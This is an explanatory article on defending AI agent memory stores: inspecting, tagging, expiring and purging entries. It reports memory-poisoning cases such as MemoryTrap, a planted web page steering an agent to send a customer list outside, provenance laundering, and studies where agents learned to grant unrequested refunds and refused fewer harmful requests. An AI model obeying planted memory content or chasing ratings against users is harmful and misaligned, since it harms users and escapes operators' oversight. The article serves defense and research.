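# Inspecting, expiring and purging AI agent memory to stop unwanted behavior being inherited

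## What an agent inherits from its memory store

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to plan a task, call tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and act on the results. Many agents also save text, such as a user's preferences, summaries of past conversations, and procedures that solved an earlier problem. Later sessions load this text, and it changes how the agent behaves. An unsafe habit can therefore pass from one session to the next, or from an old model to its replacement, without retraining. Defenders try to prevent this by inspecting the saved text, giving it an expiry date, and purging harmful entries along with anything the agent made from them.

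A model's behavior comes from its weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, and in most deployed agents these do not change after release. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, that fixed weights limit what a model can learn from new interactions. Developers therefore build agents that carry experience forward in other forms, such as memory entries, skill libraries and workflow rules.

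A memory store is everything an agent saves outside its weights that a later session can load. Each saved item is an entry, such as a one-line preference, a summary of a long conversation or a record in a searchable index. The store often includes a skill library, a set of procedures the agent can reuse on later tasks, usually saved as text files with or without code. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from an open-source security community, distinguishes short-term memory, which belongs to a single session, from long-term memory, which persists after the session that wrote it.

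### From an old event to a new decision

The cycle begins when the agent writes an entry. Suppose a customer-service agent grants a refund and the customer leaves a top rating. The run produces a trajectory (the record of what the agent observed and did) and feedback (the rating). The agent condenses both into a short lesson, perhaps that refunds lead to satisfied customers. Chen and colleagues divide this step into three parts: the agent proposes candidate updates, a selection rule chooses one based on how useful each looks and whether the agent has authority to make it, and an update mechanism commits, revises, ignores or quarantines the chosen update. They warn that a lesson's success on one task is evidence that it is useful, but not permission to apply it more widely.

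The entry then sits in a file or a database, where it affects nothing until something loads it. That happens at retrieval. When a new task arrives, the software looks for entries that seem relevant and puts them into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it responds. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the result as

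y = π([x; M(x)])

where x is the new task, M(x) is the set of entries retrieved for it, π is the model with its weights fixed, and y is the output. The same model gives a different y when M(x) changes. The agent acts on y, the action produces a new trajectory, and the cycle starts again, so an entry can help to shape the entries that follow it.

A successor is any later session, copy or replacement model that loads an earlier agent's memory store. It joins the cycle at the retrieval step and needs nothing else from the earlier agent. Replacing the model changes π in the formula but not the stored entries.

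Inherited behavior is behavior that a successor shows only because of what it loaded from the memory store. A weight-level trait is a disposition held in the model's trained parameters, so it is present whatever the store contains. Running the same model on the same tasks with and without the store roughly separates the two, since any behavior that disappears without the store was inherited. The separation is rough because a model's training also affects how closely it follows the entries it reads.

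### Planted entries and lessons from the agent's own work

Some bad entries come from outsiders. Memory poisoning means getting a harmful or false entry into a memory store so that it affects later behavior. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a case that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and named MemoryTrap. A developer copied a code repository and approved installing the software packages it depended on, both routine steps. Hostile content from the project could then reach the agent's persistent memory, its global hooks (scripts that can affect every interaction) and its system prompt (instructions that the model treats as highly trusted). The content continued to influence the agent across sessions and unrelated projects, even after reboots. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in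 version 2.1.50. This closed the path Cisco had reported by lowering the authority of stored memories, but it gave users no new way to find a planted entry.

Other bad entries arise without an attacker. An agent that records what worked will also record shortcuts that worked for bad reasons. The refund lesson is one example. It comes from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), in which a service agent began to offer refunds that nobody had asked for. The paper also describes a medical agent whose past successes led it to reassure a patient who had been shot and to suggest deep breathing.

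Defenders need different ways to find these. A planted entry comes from outside, so a good record of sources may expose it. The agent wrote the refund lesson itself, after a real task that earned a good rating, and the lesson contains no hostile instruction for a scanner to catch. One of Chen and colleagues' main findings is that legitimate content can become unsafe when reuse extends its persistence, authority or scope beyond the conditions in which it was valid.

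### What happened to refusals as memory grew

Shao and colleagues use the term "misevolution" for agents going wrong through their own learning, and believed their study was the first to examine it systematically. Two of their experiments concern memory, and each measures something different.

The first used SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarizes its past attempts into strategies and uses them on new tasks. The researchers ran it on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight coding model, and had it work through three rounds of ordinary software problems. They then gave it requests for harmful code from a benchmark called RedCode-Gen, with and without its saved strategies. Without the strategies, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests and carried out 0.6% (the attack success rate). With them, it refused 54.4% and carried out 20.6%. It neither refused nor completed the remaining 25%.

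The second experiment tested how AgentNet stores and retrieves memory. AgentNet saves successful and failed trajectories and retrieves the relevant ones. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and feedback followed by a new query, and ran them on seven models. In more than 60% of cases, leading models including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action that had previously scored well, against the interests of the user or others with a stake in the outcome. Without memory, none of the seven models gave an unsafe response.

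The zero applies only to those 40 cases, and the researchers wrote the histories by hand. The 60% figure therefore measures how readily a model follows a misleading record, not how often real stores contain one. The test still resembles a replacement model loading another agent's store, because none of the models had produced the history it read. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible and GPT-5 consistently the least, so how much behavior an agent inherits from a store depends partly on the model reading it.

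To see how such a record builds up, the researchers also simulated 100 rounds of customer service on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-72B, and tested its safety every ten rounds. Safety changed little until round 60, when it collapsed, so an audit at round 50 would have found little to worry about. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and adopted the rule that refunds earn high ratings.

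A simple instruction telling the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide for itself helped somewhat. SE-Agent's attack success fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, and its refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. In the AgentNet cases, the average unsafe rate fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Neither agent returned to its behavior without memory, which is a reason to control what enters the store as well as how the model reads it.

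### Harmless experience, and why it does harm

The SE-Agent result did not rule out an effect of prompt length. Adding memory makes the prompt longer, and long prompts can degrade a model's behavior whatever they contain. Zhao and colleagues tested for this in a wider study of seven models and two memory systems. Agent Workflow Memory used a store that the researchers had filled in advance and then frozen, while ReasoningBank kept adding entries as the agent worked. In the main experiments, every entry came from a harmless task.

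With the frozen store, attack success rose for all seven models on all three safety benchmarks. The increase was 6 to 14 percentage points on BrowserART, a set of harmful web-browsing requests, 3 to 12 points on harmful household instructions, and only about 2 to 7 points on the web tasks of a third benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench. The length test covered five of the models and used only the growing store. The researchers took the retrieved entries out and padded the system instructions to the same length. The results on BrowserART were as follows (attack success, in percent):

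| Model | Before any memory | With retrieved entries | Same length, no entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Padding accounts for very little of the rise, so most of it must come from what the entries contain. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which retrieval had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the retrieved entry described either an action that is harmless in one setting but dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame, or a generic procedure, such as opening something and placing an object inside. Entries drawn from completed tasks describe how to proceed but almost never when to stop, and the agents became more inclined to act. Retrieving more of these entries strengthened the effect, even though each was harmless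 alone.

In a smaller group of cases, the memory entry only fixed the format of the agent's output, so a task that had previously failed ran to completion. These made up up to 39% of the flipped cases on the household benchmark (for Claude 4.5 Sonnet) and far fewer on BrowserART. Part of the measured rise therefore comes from the agent getting better at tasks it was already willing to attempt.

Safety also did not recover on its own. With the growing store, attack success climbed early and stayed high, and safety kept falling in runs of more than 800 steps. When the researchers mixed 50 harmful tasks into the agent's experience and stored its refusals, attack success rose much less. However, the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had started to refuse them too.

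All the models in both studies are older than today's frontier models, so the exact rates may not carry over. The effect went in the same direction in every model that Zhao and colleagues tested.

### The defender's checks, in working order

Six checks follow from the cycle:

1. Read: list every entry that a successor will load, and read it.
2. Tag: record each entry's provenance, meaning who or what supplied it and through which channel it arrived.
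3. Quarantine: keep a new entry where it cannot influence the agent until someone or something has verified it.
4. Expire: give each entry a date after which it loses its influence unless someone renews it.
5. Retire: withdraw learned skills that turn out to be unsafe or obsolete, before new sessions pick them up.
6. Purge: remove a bad entry together with the summaries, plans, skills and other derived artifacts that preserve its influence, and test that the behavior has gone.

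The closest thing to an industry statement of these checks is the Memory and Context Poisoning entry (ASI06) in OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2025), which had more than 100 contributors. Its co-lead argues that context an agent keeps and reuses deserves the same scrutiny that security teams already give to credentials and execution paths. In *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, Velida quotes the entry's nine guidelines and applies them to a health-data agent he built. The guidelines call for scanning new entries before the agent saves them, attributing each entry to a source, supporting quarantine and rollback, and expiring memory that nobody has verified. OWASP also has a reference implementation, Agent Memory Guard. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, it screens every read and write, can redact, quarantine or block what it finds, and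 takes snapshots so an operator can restore an earlier state.

One guideline is that developers should prevent an agent's outputs from automatically returning to trusted memory. SE-Agent and ReasoningBank learn by reusing summaries of their own runs, so for agents like these the guideline in effect requires checking summaries before storing them. Developers can easily put off such checks. Velida's application, for example, saved messages without scanning them and set no expiry date for stored conversations.

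None of the nine guidelines, as Velida quotes them, mentions retiring a learned skill or tracing what an agent has derived from a bad entry. Chen and colleagues found plenty of research on admitting and retrieving entries, but little on repairing what an agent derives from them or on retesting the agent once it resumes learning.

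## Listing what a successor will load, and reading it

Before reading an agent's memory, the defender has to list every place from which a successor can load text. Saved text often sits in several places, and a successor may also load text that few people think of as memory, such as the description of a tool. For each place, the defender records who can write to it and when a successor loads it.

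| Place | Who can write to it | When a successor loads it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | People with access to the project or the machine, and often the agent | Usually at the start of a session |
| Memory files | The agent, its user, and outsiders whose content steers the agent into saving something | At the start, or when a task calls for them |
| Vector records (text indexed by meaning) | Software that extracts facts from conversations, and programs with access to the index | When a search matches the task |
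| Summaries | The agent, or a background process that condenses older entries | At the start, or in place of the originals |
| Transcripts of past sessions | The user and the agent, plus anyone behind a web page or tool output that the agent read | When the agent resumes or searches an old session |
| Skill folders | Developers, the agent, and publishers of shared skills | When a user invokes the skill or the model selects it |
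| Tool descriptions | Whoever maintains the tool | Whenever the session has access to the tool |
| Backups and old versions | Whoever wrote the original text | After someone restores them |

Some saved items contain almost no prose, so a reviewer looking for suspicious sentences could miss them. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey 435 works and argue that "memory" is too narrow a category. They prefer "persistent state", which also covers lists of unfinished tasks, permissions, stored credentials, and triggers that make an agent act unprompted. These belong on the list too, because a stored credential can go on granting access after its owner meant it to lapse, and a trigger can start a task with no user present.

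There is more research on filling a memory store than on checking it. Ding and colleagues labelled each work with all the operations it covers. Retrieving entries came up in 269 works and writing them in 200, but auditing in only 88, forgetting in 66 and rollback (restoring an earlier state) in 27. Only 72 works considered what gives an entry the authority to influence an action. None reported how often recovery from a corrupted store succeeded or what resources it took. The researchers aimed most of their searches at the neglected topics, so a neutral search might have found a greater imbalance. They describe the counts as estimates for the works they coded, not a census of the field. The gap is narrowing, with the share of works that touch on auditing, forgetting or rollback rising from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

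### Files on disk and files that load

Claude Code, the coding agent in the MemoryTrap case, is a good example because its documentation is detailed. According to Anthropic, people write its instructions in files named CLAUDE.md, and the agent keeps its own notes in a separate folder. At launch, the software joins the CLAUDE.md files from the working directory and every directory above it, along with any personal and organization-wide ones. A CLAUDE.md in a subdirectory loads only when the agent opens another file there. CLAUDE.md files can import other files, which can import more, to a depth of four. The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to the agent's notes, whichever comes first, load at the start of every conversation, and the agent opens the notes themselves as it needs them.

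A list of files on disk may include text that a session never loads, while a list made at launch leaves out text loaded later. Claude Code has one command that shows which instruction files loaded at launch, and another that lists memory locations and opens the files for reading. Developers can also attach a script that logs each instruction file as it loads, with the time and the reason. The log does not cover the agent's own notes. The agent reads those with ordinary file tools, so a reviewer has to look for those reads among its tool calls.

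The text an agent loads can change even when nobody edits it. Since version 2.1.277, Claude Code can read AGENTS.md, an instruction file that other coding agents also use. By default, it does so only when it finds no project CLAUDE.md in the working directory or above it. An upgrade could therefore load a file that had sat unused for months. Before version 2.1.280, neither of the two listing commands showed an AGENTS.md loaded this way. Two colleagues can also load different text from the same project. If one of them adds a file of personal project instructions, AGENTS.md stops loading in that person's sessions but still loads in the other's.

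The safest way to list what a successor will load is to run a trial session with the same version, account and folder it will have in real use. The defender then adds any places that a longer task might read but the trial did not, and repeats the process after every upgrade.

### How far one entry can travel

The list also needs to record which sessions, users and agents can read each entry. That reach was much of the danger in the MemoryTrap case. Cisco researcher Idan Habler explains in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* that one altered memory object could spread to other sessions, users and subagents (helper agents that a main agent starts for part of a job). He was describing what the flaw allowed before it was fixed, and he doesn't say how many people, if any, it affected.

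Which sessions load an entry depends on where it is stored. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code currently keeps the agent's own notes on one machine. A subagent does not load the main conversation's notes unless it is a fork, a copy that inherits the whole conversation. A project's CLAUDE.md is shared with the whole team through version control, so a bad sentence there could affect everyone's sessions, while the same sentence in the agent's notes could affect one developer's.

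Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes the memory stores in Managed Agents, a service for running agents built on Claude. Several sessions can share one store, and each can write to it unless the developer chooses read-only access. Anthropic warns that an agent handling untrusted input could save malicious content, which later sessions would read as trusted memory. It recommends read-only access for any store the agent doesn't need to change. The service also copies each store's description and any instructions for using it into the system prompt, so a reviewer who reads only the entries would miss both.

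It can be hard to tell who is able to write to an agent's memory. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, saves facts about a project that every contributor's sessions can use. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory*, some of these facts can come from pull requests (proposed code changes) that the maintainers closed without merging, so someone whose code the project rejected might still supply an entry. Copilot checks that the current code supports a fact before acting on it. That is a reasonable test for a claim about the code, but it would not help with a general rule about how to behave. GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026) explains that the prompt asking a user for permission to save an entry now shows whether only that user or all contributors will see it.

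### What products let an operator see and undo

After finding the stores, an operator needs to read them, see what has changed, and restore an earlier version if something is wrong. Support for this varies a good deal. Managed Agents and Google's Memory Bank are services for developers who build agents, while ChatGPT is a consumer product. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* describes Memory Bank, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains ChatGPT's controls.

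| | Managed Agents | Memory Bank | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| View | Full text of every entry, with export | Current entries and their earlier revisions | A summary that may leave things out; some users also have a list of saved memories |
| Compare versions | Every change adds a version that records who made it | Every change adds a revision by default | Version history for saved memories on some plans |
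| Roll back | Write the old text back by hand | A dedicated rollback command | Correct or delete an item |
| Delete | Removes the entry; old versions remain for a time | Removes the entry; revisions remain for up to 48 hours | Removes the saved memory; the original chat remains |

Managed Agents comes closest to a full audit trail. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* says each version identifies the user, API key, service account or agent session that made a change. If an agent made the change, the record names the session but not the person who started it, so an investigator has to look that up separately. Anthropic keeps old versions for 30 days, and the most recent ones for longer. A team that reviews its stores once a quarter would need to export the history before the 30 days are up.

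Memory Bank keeps revisions for 365 days by default, but for at most 48 hours after an entry is deleted. When the software merges new facts into old entries, it may delete an entry that new information contradicts, even if no person asked for the deletion. A weekly review could therefore come too late to restore the entry. Google Cloud also lets developers turn off revisions, either for the whole service or for a single request, so anyone relying on the history should first check which programs can write without leaving a revision.

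When Memory Bank changes an entry based on a conversation, the revision shows the newly extracted fact separately from the merged result. This is especially useful to a reviewer, who can check whether the conversation supported the fact and whether the merge altered its meaning.

ChatGPT users cannot make a complete list of what it remembers. OpenAI says that the memory summary may omit details, and that the sources listed under a response may not include everything that shaped it. Some controls also do less than their names suggest. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up, but leaves the original source in place. Deleting a chat may leave behind a memory that ChatGPT saved from it. Asking Copilot to forget a cloud memory only downvotes it, according to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, and users have to go to GitHub's settings to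 delete it permanently.

Even a good rollback restores only the text of the entry. It does not undo what the agent did, or what else it wrote, while the bad version was live.

### Reading changes first, then by consequence

When the list is complete, somebody should read the whole store at least once. Later reviews can then concentrate on what has changed, but comparing two versions is of little use if nobody checked the first.

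Anthropic supplies a content hash for each entry in a Managed Agents store. The hash is a short code computed from the entry's text, and it changes whenever the text does. A script can find changes with little work by comparing today's hashes with those from the last review, then fetch only the entries that differ. It should also compare file paths, because renaming an entry leaves the hash the same but may move the entry to a folder that agents consult for a different purpose.

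A reviewer can judge a change to memory more easily when they can see the event that prompted it. For example, the rule that refunds earn high ratings, from Shao and colleagues' customer-service simulation, would look like a fair observation about customers if the reviewer saw it only as a new line in a file. A reviewer who could also see that it rested on one unreasonable refund would have grounds to reject it. Reviewers should therefore have the old text, the new text and the part of the transcript that led to the change.

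Some changes matter much more than others. Ding and colleagues offer questions for telling them apart, including what gives an entry authority, who may use it, and whether it is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment the agent can carry out. A defender can use the answers to decide what to read first. Entries that grant permissions or trigger actions come first, along with skills that run code. Next come instructions that load in every session or reach many users, and then anything an outsider could have influenced. A note about one user's preferred date format can wait. An entry can be consequential without suspicious wording, and a clearly written skill that does its job well can still be unsafe.

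The reviewer can check a random sample of whatever is left. A clean sample is weaker evidence than it may seem, as an illustration with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a store has 1,000 entries, 10 of them unsafe, and that a reviewer reads 100 at random. The chance that all ten unsafe entries fall among the 900 unread ones is

(900/1000) × (899/999) × … × (891/991) ≈ 0.35

Even a reviewer who never makes a mistake would therefore find nothing wrong about 35% of the time. If the reviewer recognizes only half the unsafe entries they read, the chance of finding nothing rises to about 60%. A perfect reviewer would have to read about 260 entries to bring the chance of finding nothing below 5%.

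Sampling is even less likely to find a bad entry when there is only one, which may be all an attacker needs. A sample of 100 would miss it 90% of the time, and even a reviewer who recognizes every bad entry would have to read 950 of the 1,000 entries for a 95% chance of finding it. Sampling also removes few of the unsafe entries. In the original example, the sample contains one of the ten on average, which leaves nine in the store. Finding an unsafe entry in a sample is a good reason to read the whole store, but a sample with none is weak evidence that the unread entries are safe.

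Sorting by consequence helps only if it separates the unsafe entries from the rest. Suppose 8 of the 10 unsafe entries are among the 200 entries that the reviewer ranks highest. Reading those 200 and a random 100 of the others would turn up at least 8, compared with an average of 3 from reading 300 at random. If the ranking is no better than chance, the expected number is also 3.

### Whether reviewers can keep up

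Agents write quickly, and the best recent evidence on whether people can keep up comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, and automated review covered more of them than human review did. The remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment.

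He and colleagues found that the rates of reverted changes and later fixes in the company's code stayed flat, so the lost reviews may not have been catching much. That is less reassuring for memory. Faulty code often fails a test or breaks something a user notices, and a developer then fixes it. But a bad memory entry can produce results that look like success, as the refund rule did, and then nobody has a reason to revert it.

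Other organizations report similar pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes pull requests arriving faster than people can review them, which can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Some teams have chosen to stop human review. The paper quotes agent instructions from the company StrongDM, under which people must not review the code.

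Permission requests may be a closer match for memory than code review is, because an agent often saves an entry through a file operation mid-task, and the change may never appear in the code a developer reviews. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. A team therefore cannot assume that developers who review code carefully also check what the agent saves.

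Awareness of the risks does not seem to be enough either. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not. Wu and colleagues measured an association, and heavy users may come across more incidents and more prompts. The answers are self-reported, and the researchers recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, so the 61% may not hold for developers in general.

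These studies measured workload and habits. None of them tested how many unsafe memory entries a careful reader catches, so the 50% recognition rate in the illustration above could be too high or too low.

An agent's memory can be too large for a person to review in full. Under Anthropic's documented limits, a single Managed Agents session can attach eight stores of 2,000 entries each, or 16,000 in total, and one entry can run to about 25,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book. Versioning and sorting by consequence partly solve this problem, because if an agent changes 20 entries in a week, the reviewer has 20 to read, however large the store. Read-only access reduces the work further, since a session that can't write to memory creates no new changes to review. Developers seem to want such limits. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy,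 more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

But the amount of reading this saves depends on how much the agent rewrites. Managed Agents offers a "dreaming" session, which consolidates scattered entries into a new store and leaves the original unchanged. Every entry in the new store is new, so the reviewer can't get a short list of changes from the version history. Anthropic suggests switching sessions over to the new store and then archiving or deleting the old one. A cautious operator would keep the original until someone has compared the two, and would run consolidations no more often than people can check them. Automated screening can do some of this reading, but it also misses things.

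Sorting entries by consequence would not have helped with the harmless entries in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, because no single entry caused the behavior. To detect that kind of inherited behavior, the defender has to compare runs with and without the memory store.

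## Recording where each entry came from

The text of an entry rarely shows where it came from. "Send the weekly report to the finance address" could be a user's instruction, a line from a web page or the agent's own guess, and each deserves a different amount of trust. If the store records each entry's source, a reviewer can tell these cases apart, and software can limit how the agent uses an entry without analyzing its wording.

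### What a provenance tag holds

A provenance tag is a set of fields that the software stores with an entry's text. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes a defense called TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable), which gives every entry five fields. For a note that an agent took from a web page, they might look like this:

| Field | Example |
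|---|---|
| Content | A short summary of advice about backups |
| Origin | Untrusted external source |
| Scope | This user's research tasks |
| Time written | 3 March, 14:20 |
| Permitted use | None for consequential actions |

*ClawMMU* (2026) proposes a similar tag and defines scope as the tasks and sessions that may use an entry. A survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), recommends recording more, including the supporting evidence, the operation that produced the text and any later changes. With these details, a reviewer can separate what the agent observed from what it inferred. The software has to capture them when it writes the entry, because anyone who checks an untagged entry later has only the text.

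### Why the channel decides the origin

The software around the model should assign each entry's origin based on the channel through which the text arrived. A model would have to infer the origin from the text itself, so whoever wrote the text could influence its answer. In one of Louck's tests, the attacker planted false claims that the finance department or a bank had verified the content. These attacks succeeded 22.2% of the time with no defense and 12.9% of the time when a model screened entries for malicious text. Such claims don't affect the origin that the software assigns, because it records the text as coming from a web page regardless of what the text says.

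There is also a mathematical limit to what any system can learn from text alone. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, express it as

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

Here p_L is the chance that the system accepts a value, such as an account number, from a record that a legitimate source wrote, and p_A is the chance that it accepts one from an attacker's record. P_L and P_A are the distributions of what the system reads in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart these distributions are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). If an attacker copies the format and typical values of genuine records, and nothing else in the text differs, TV is 0. The system then accepts forged records exactly as often as genuine ones, and a more capable model doesn't help because it reads the same text.

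A channel label avoids this problem because assigning it doesn't require knowing whether the text is true. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a memory system built on such labels, in which a program can mark its own entries as less trusted than itself but never as more trusted. An entry's trust level in that system doesn't establish whether the entry is accurate.

### How TMA-NM decides what an entry may do

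TMA-NM recognizes four origins and sets a permitted use for each. These rules apply to consequential actions, such as making a payment, changing a setting or sending data elsewhere.

| Origin | Permitted use |
|---|---|
| User | Can justify a consequential action |
| Trusted tool | Can justify a consequential action |
| Agent | Information only |
| Untrusted external source | No influence on consequential actions |

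Anything the agent derives from these entries gets the lowest trust level among its sources. A summary of three user messages and one web page therefore counts as untrusted. Likewise, if untrusted text goes into a call to a trusted tool, the result is untrusted. The software can apply this rule without inspecting the tool's internals because it controls the tool's inputs.

Outside information is often useful, so TMA-NM has two ways to promote an untrusted value. At least two independent trusted sources can confirm it, such as a company's supplier registry and its bank. Otherwise, the user can authorize the action that uses the value. The authorization covers one tool, one value and one amount, works only once, and becomes void if the value changes before the action runs.

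Sources count as independent only if they have separate identities and administrators and don't draw on the same upstream data. Louck tested this on three models by letting the attacker control some of the trusted sources. No attacks succeeded when the attacker controlled one source. When the attacker controlled two independent sources, 67% succeeded, and requiring a third source brought the rate back to zero. When the two compromised sources shared an upstream supplier, 67% of attacks also succeeded if the software merely counted sources, but none did if it checked for the shared supplier.

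The table of permitted uses is stricter than Louck's final check, which, as written, stops a value only if it came from an untrusted entry. A payee that appears only in the agent's own note, with no untrusted source, would therefore pass, although the table allows such notes only to provide information. *ClawMMU* closes this gap by treating the model itself as an untrusted input. Everything the model writes stays at the lowest level of authority until the owner raises it, either directly or through an approval given in advance.

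### One web page, from reading to refusal

Louck describes an attack that takes weeks to have any effect. An agent researching a task reads a web page designed to make the agent send the company's customer list to an outside address whenever someone mentions backups. The page arrives through the web channel, so the software labels it as untrusted.

The agent then saves a note about the page in its own words. The note reads like ordinary advice, and a system that tracked only authorship would record the agent as its origin. TMA-NM labels the note untrusted because the page was one of its sources.

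Weeks later, in an unrelated session, the user asks about backups. The agent retrieves the note and proposes to send the customer list. Before the action runs, the software identifies the most important value, the recipient's address, and finds that it came from an untrusted entry. No trusted source confirms the address and the user has not authorized the transfer, so the software blocks the action and logs the decision.

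The refusal leaves the note in the store, and the agent can still repeat the note's advice in an answer because TMA-NM does not block answers. The transfer would also go ahead if the user approved it when asked. This is a weakness because many developers in Wu and colleagues' survey often approved agent actions without looking closely.

### Three ways an entry loses its origin

Laundering happens when an entry loses its untrusted origin because the agent rewrites, echoes or repeats it. Louck describes three forms. In the backup example, the agent launders the page by summarizing it. A trusted tool can also return text that an attacker supplied, so the text seems to come from the tool. An attacker can also plant the same claim in several places, so independent sources seem to agree. TMA-NM handles the first two forms through inheritance and the third by counting only trusted sources, so ten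 web pages that repeat a claim add nothing.

A separate study, *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), found that summarizing very often causes this loss. Six small open-weight models condensed what an agent had seen into memory entries. On tasks adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools, 96% to 100% of the entries presented outside content as the user's own history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed. The instructions asked for helpful memories and did not mention tracking sources, so the result describes ordinary rather than careful summarizing.

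Xu and colleagues' own defense follows much the same principle as TMA-NM. A summary may preserve information but must not raise its authority, and the final check uses labels kept by the platform, never the summary's wording. A note containing the words "user-confirmed" gains no authority unless the platform recorded a confirmation. The software treats an entry with no label as coming from an unknown source, the lowest of its six levels. With correct labels, the defense blocked every unauthorized high-risk action in the tests.

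### Three theorems about a small model

Louck goes beyond testing and tries to prove which kinds of defense can work. Let D(x) be the authority that a defense D gives to entry x, on the scale untrusted < agent < trusted. The defense is malleable if some series of laundering steps τ can raise that authority:

D(τ(x)) > D(x)

To test this, Louck wrote a simplified model of an agent's memory and used TLC, a program that explores every state such a model can reach. This gave three theorems:

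1. A defense is unsafe if it decides from an entry's content, or from a derivation link that laundering can break. TLC found a short counterexample in which the agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on it.
2. Fixing the origin at the time of writing is necessary. Without it, the model can reach a state in which untrusted text causes a consequential action.
3. Fixing the origin is sufficient when combined with the promotion rules. TLC found no unsafe state among the 3,270 that the model could reach.

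These results apply to a very small system, with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement for two independent sources. Louck also used TLC to show that no single step leads from a safe state to an unsafe one, and argued by hand that this holds for a store of any size. A fully mechanical proof for larger stores does not yet exist.

The third theorem's safety guarantee follows almost directly from the model's rules, which let an action run only if it meets the condition that defines safety. The theorem is more useful as a list of what an attacker would have to do to succeed: forge an origin label, compromise two independent trusted sources, or take over the channel through which the user authorizes actions. It doesn't show how hard any of these would be in a real product, because the model assumes that every label is correct.

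### What the benchmark measured

Louck then compared TMA-NM with three other kinds of defense, and with no defense, on eight models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced these at the frontier. The direct attack used the planted text as it was, while the laundered attacks used the three methods above. The results, in percent, were:

| Defense | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed when trusted sources agreed |
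|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| Scoring entries by content | 0 | 68 | 100 |
| Derivation records | 0 | 47 | 100 |
| Tracking untrusted data within one session | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Two of the three rival defenses did no better against laundered attacks than having no defense. TMA-NM stopped all 192 attempts in each of the four attack categories, which is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 2%. It also allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources supported, and asked the user to confirm every legitimate action that they did not. In a larger test, removing the promotion rules left attack success at zero but cut task completion from 96% to 77%.

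Louck built the defense and the benchmark, and wrote the rules that represented the rival defenses. For example, the rival that tracked data within one session treated stored memory as clean, so it was bound to fail a test of poisoned memory. The test software gave TMA-NM correct origin labels, and its score of zero shows that the check works when the labels are right. Nobody has yet reported an independent test in a product where the labels might be wrong.

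Louck also tested TMA-NM with Mem0, a memory system already used in production, which rewrites entries as it stores them. Attacks succeeded in half of the 96 runs without the defense and in none with it. The labels survived the rewriting because the software stored them separately from the text. TMA-NM also stopped four published attacks that other researchers had designed, though Louck had adapted them for the benchmark.

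### When the software assigns the wrong label

Fei and colleagues found that source labels can be wrong in widely used products. When a conversation becomes too long for the model's context, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex condense the earlier part into a summary, a process called compaction. In all 1,108 automatic compactions the researchers recorded, the software inserted the summary as a user message. The model had written it, partly from web pages and documents, but any program relying on the label would treat it as the user's own words.

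The researchers tested how this affected Progent, a defense that works out an agent's permissions from the user's request. In one test, the user had stated which account to pay, but a notice that the agent read gave an attacker's account instead. After compaction, when the user asked to pay the rent, one policy generator permitted payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases and another did so in 59%. Policies based on the user's actual words never permitted it. Fei and colleagues did not test TMA-NM, but it would be exposed to the same mistake because it lets user messages justify actions.

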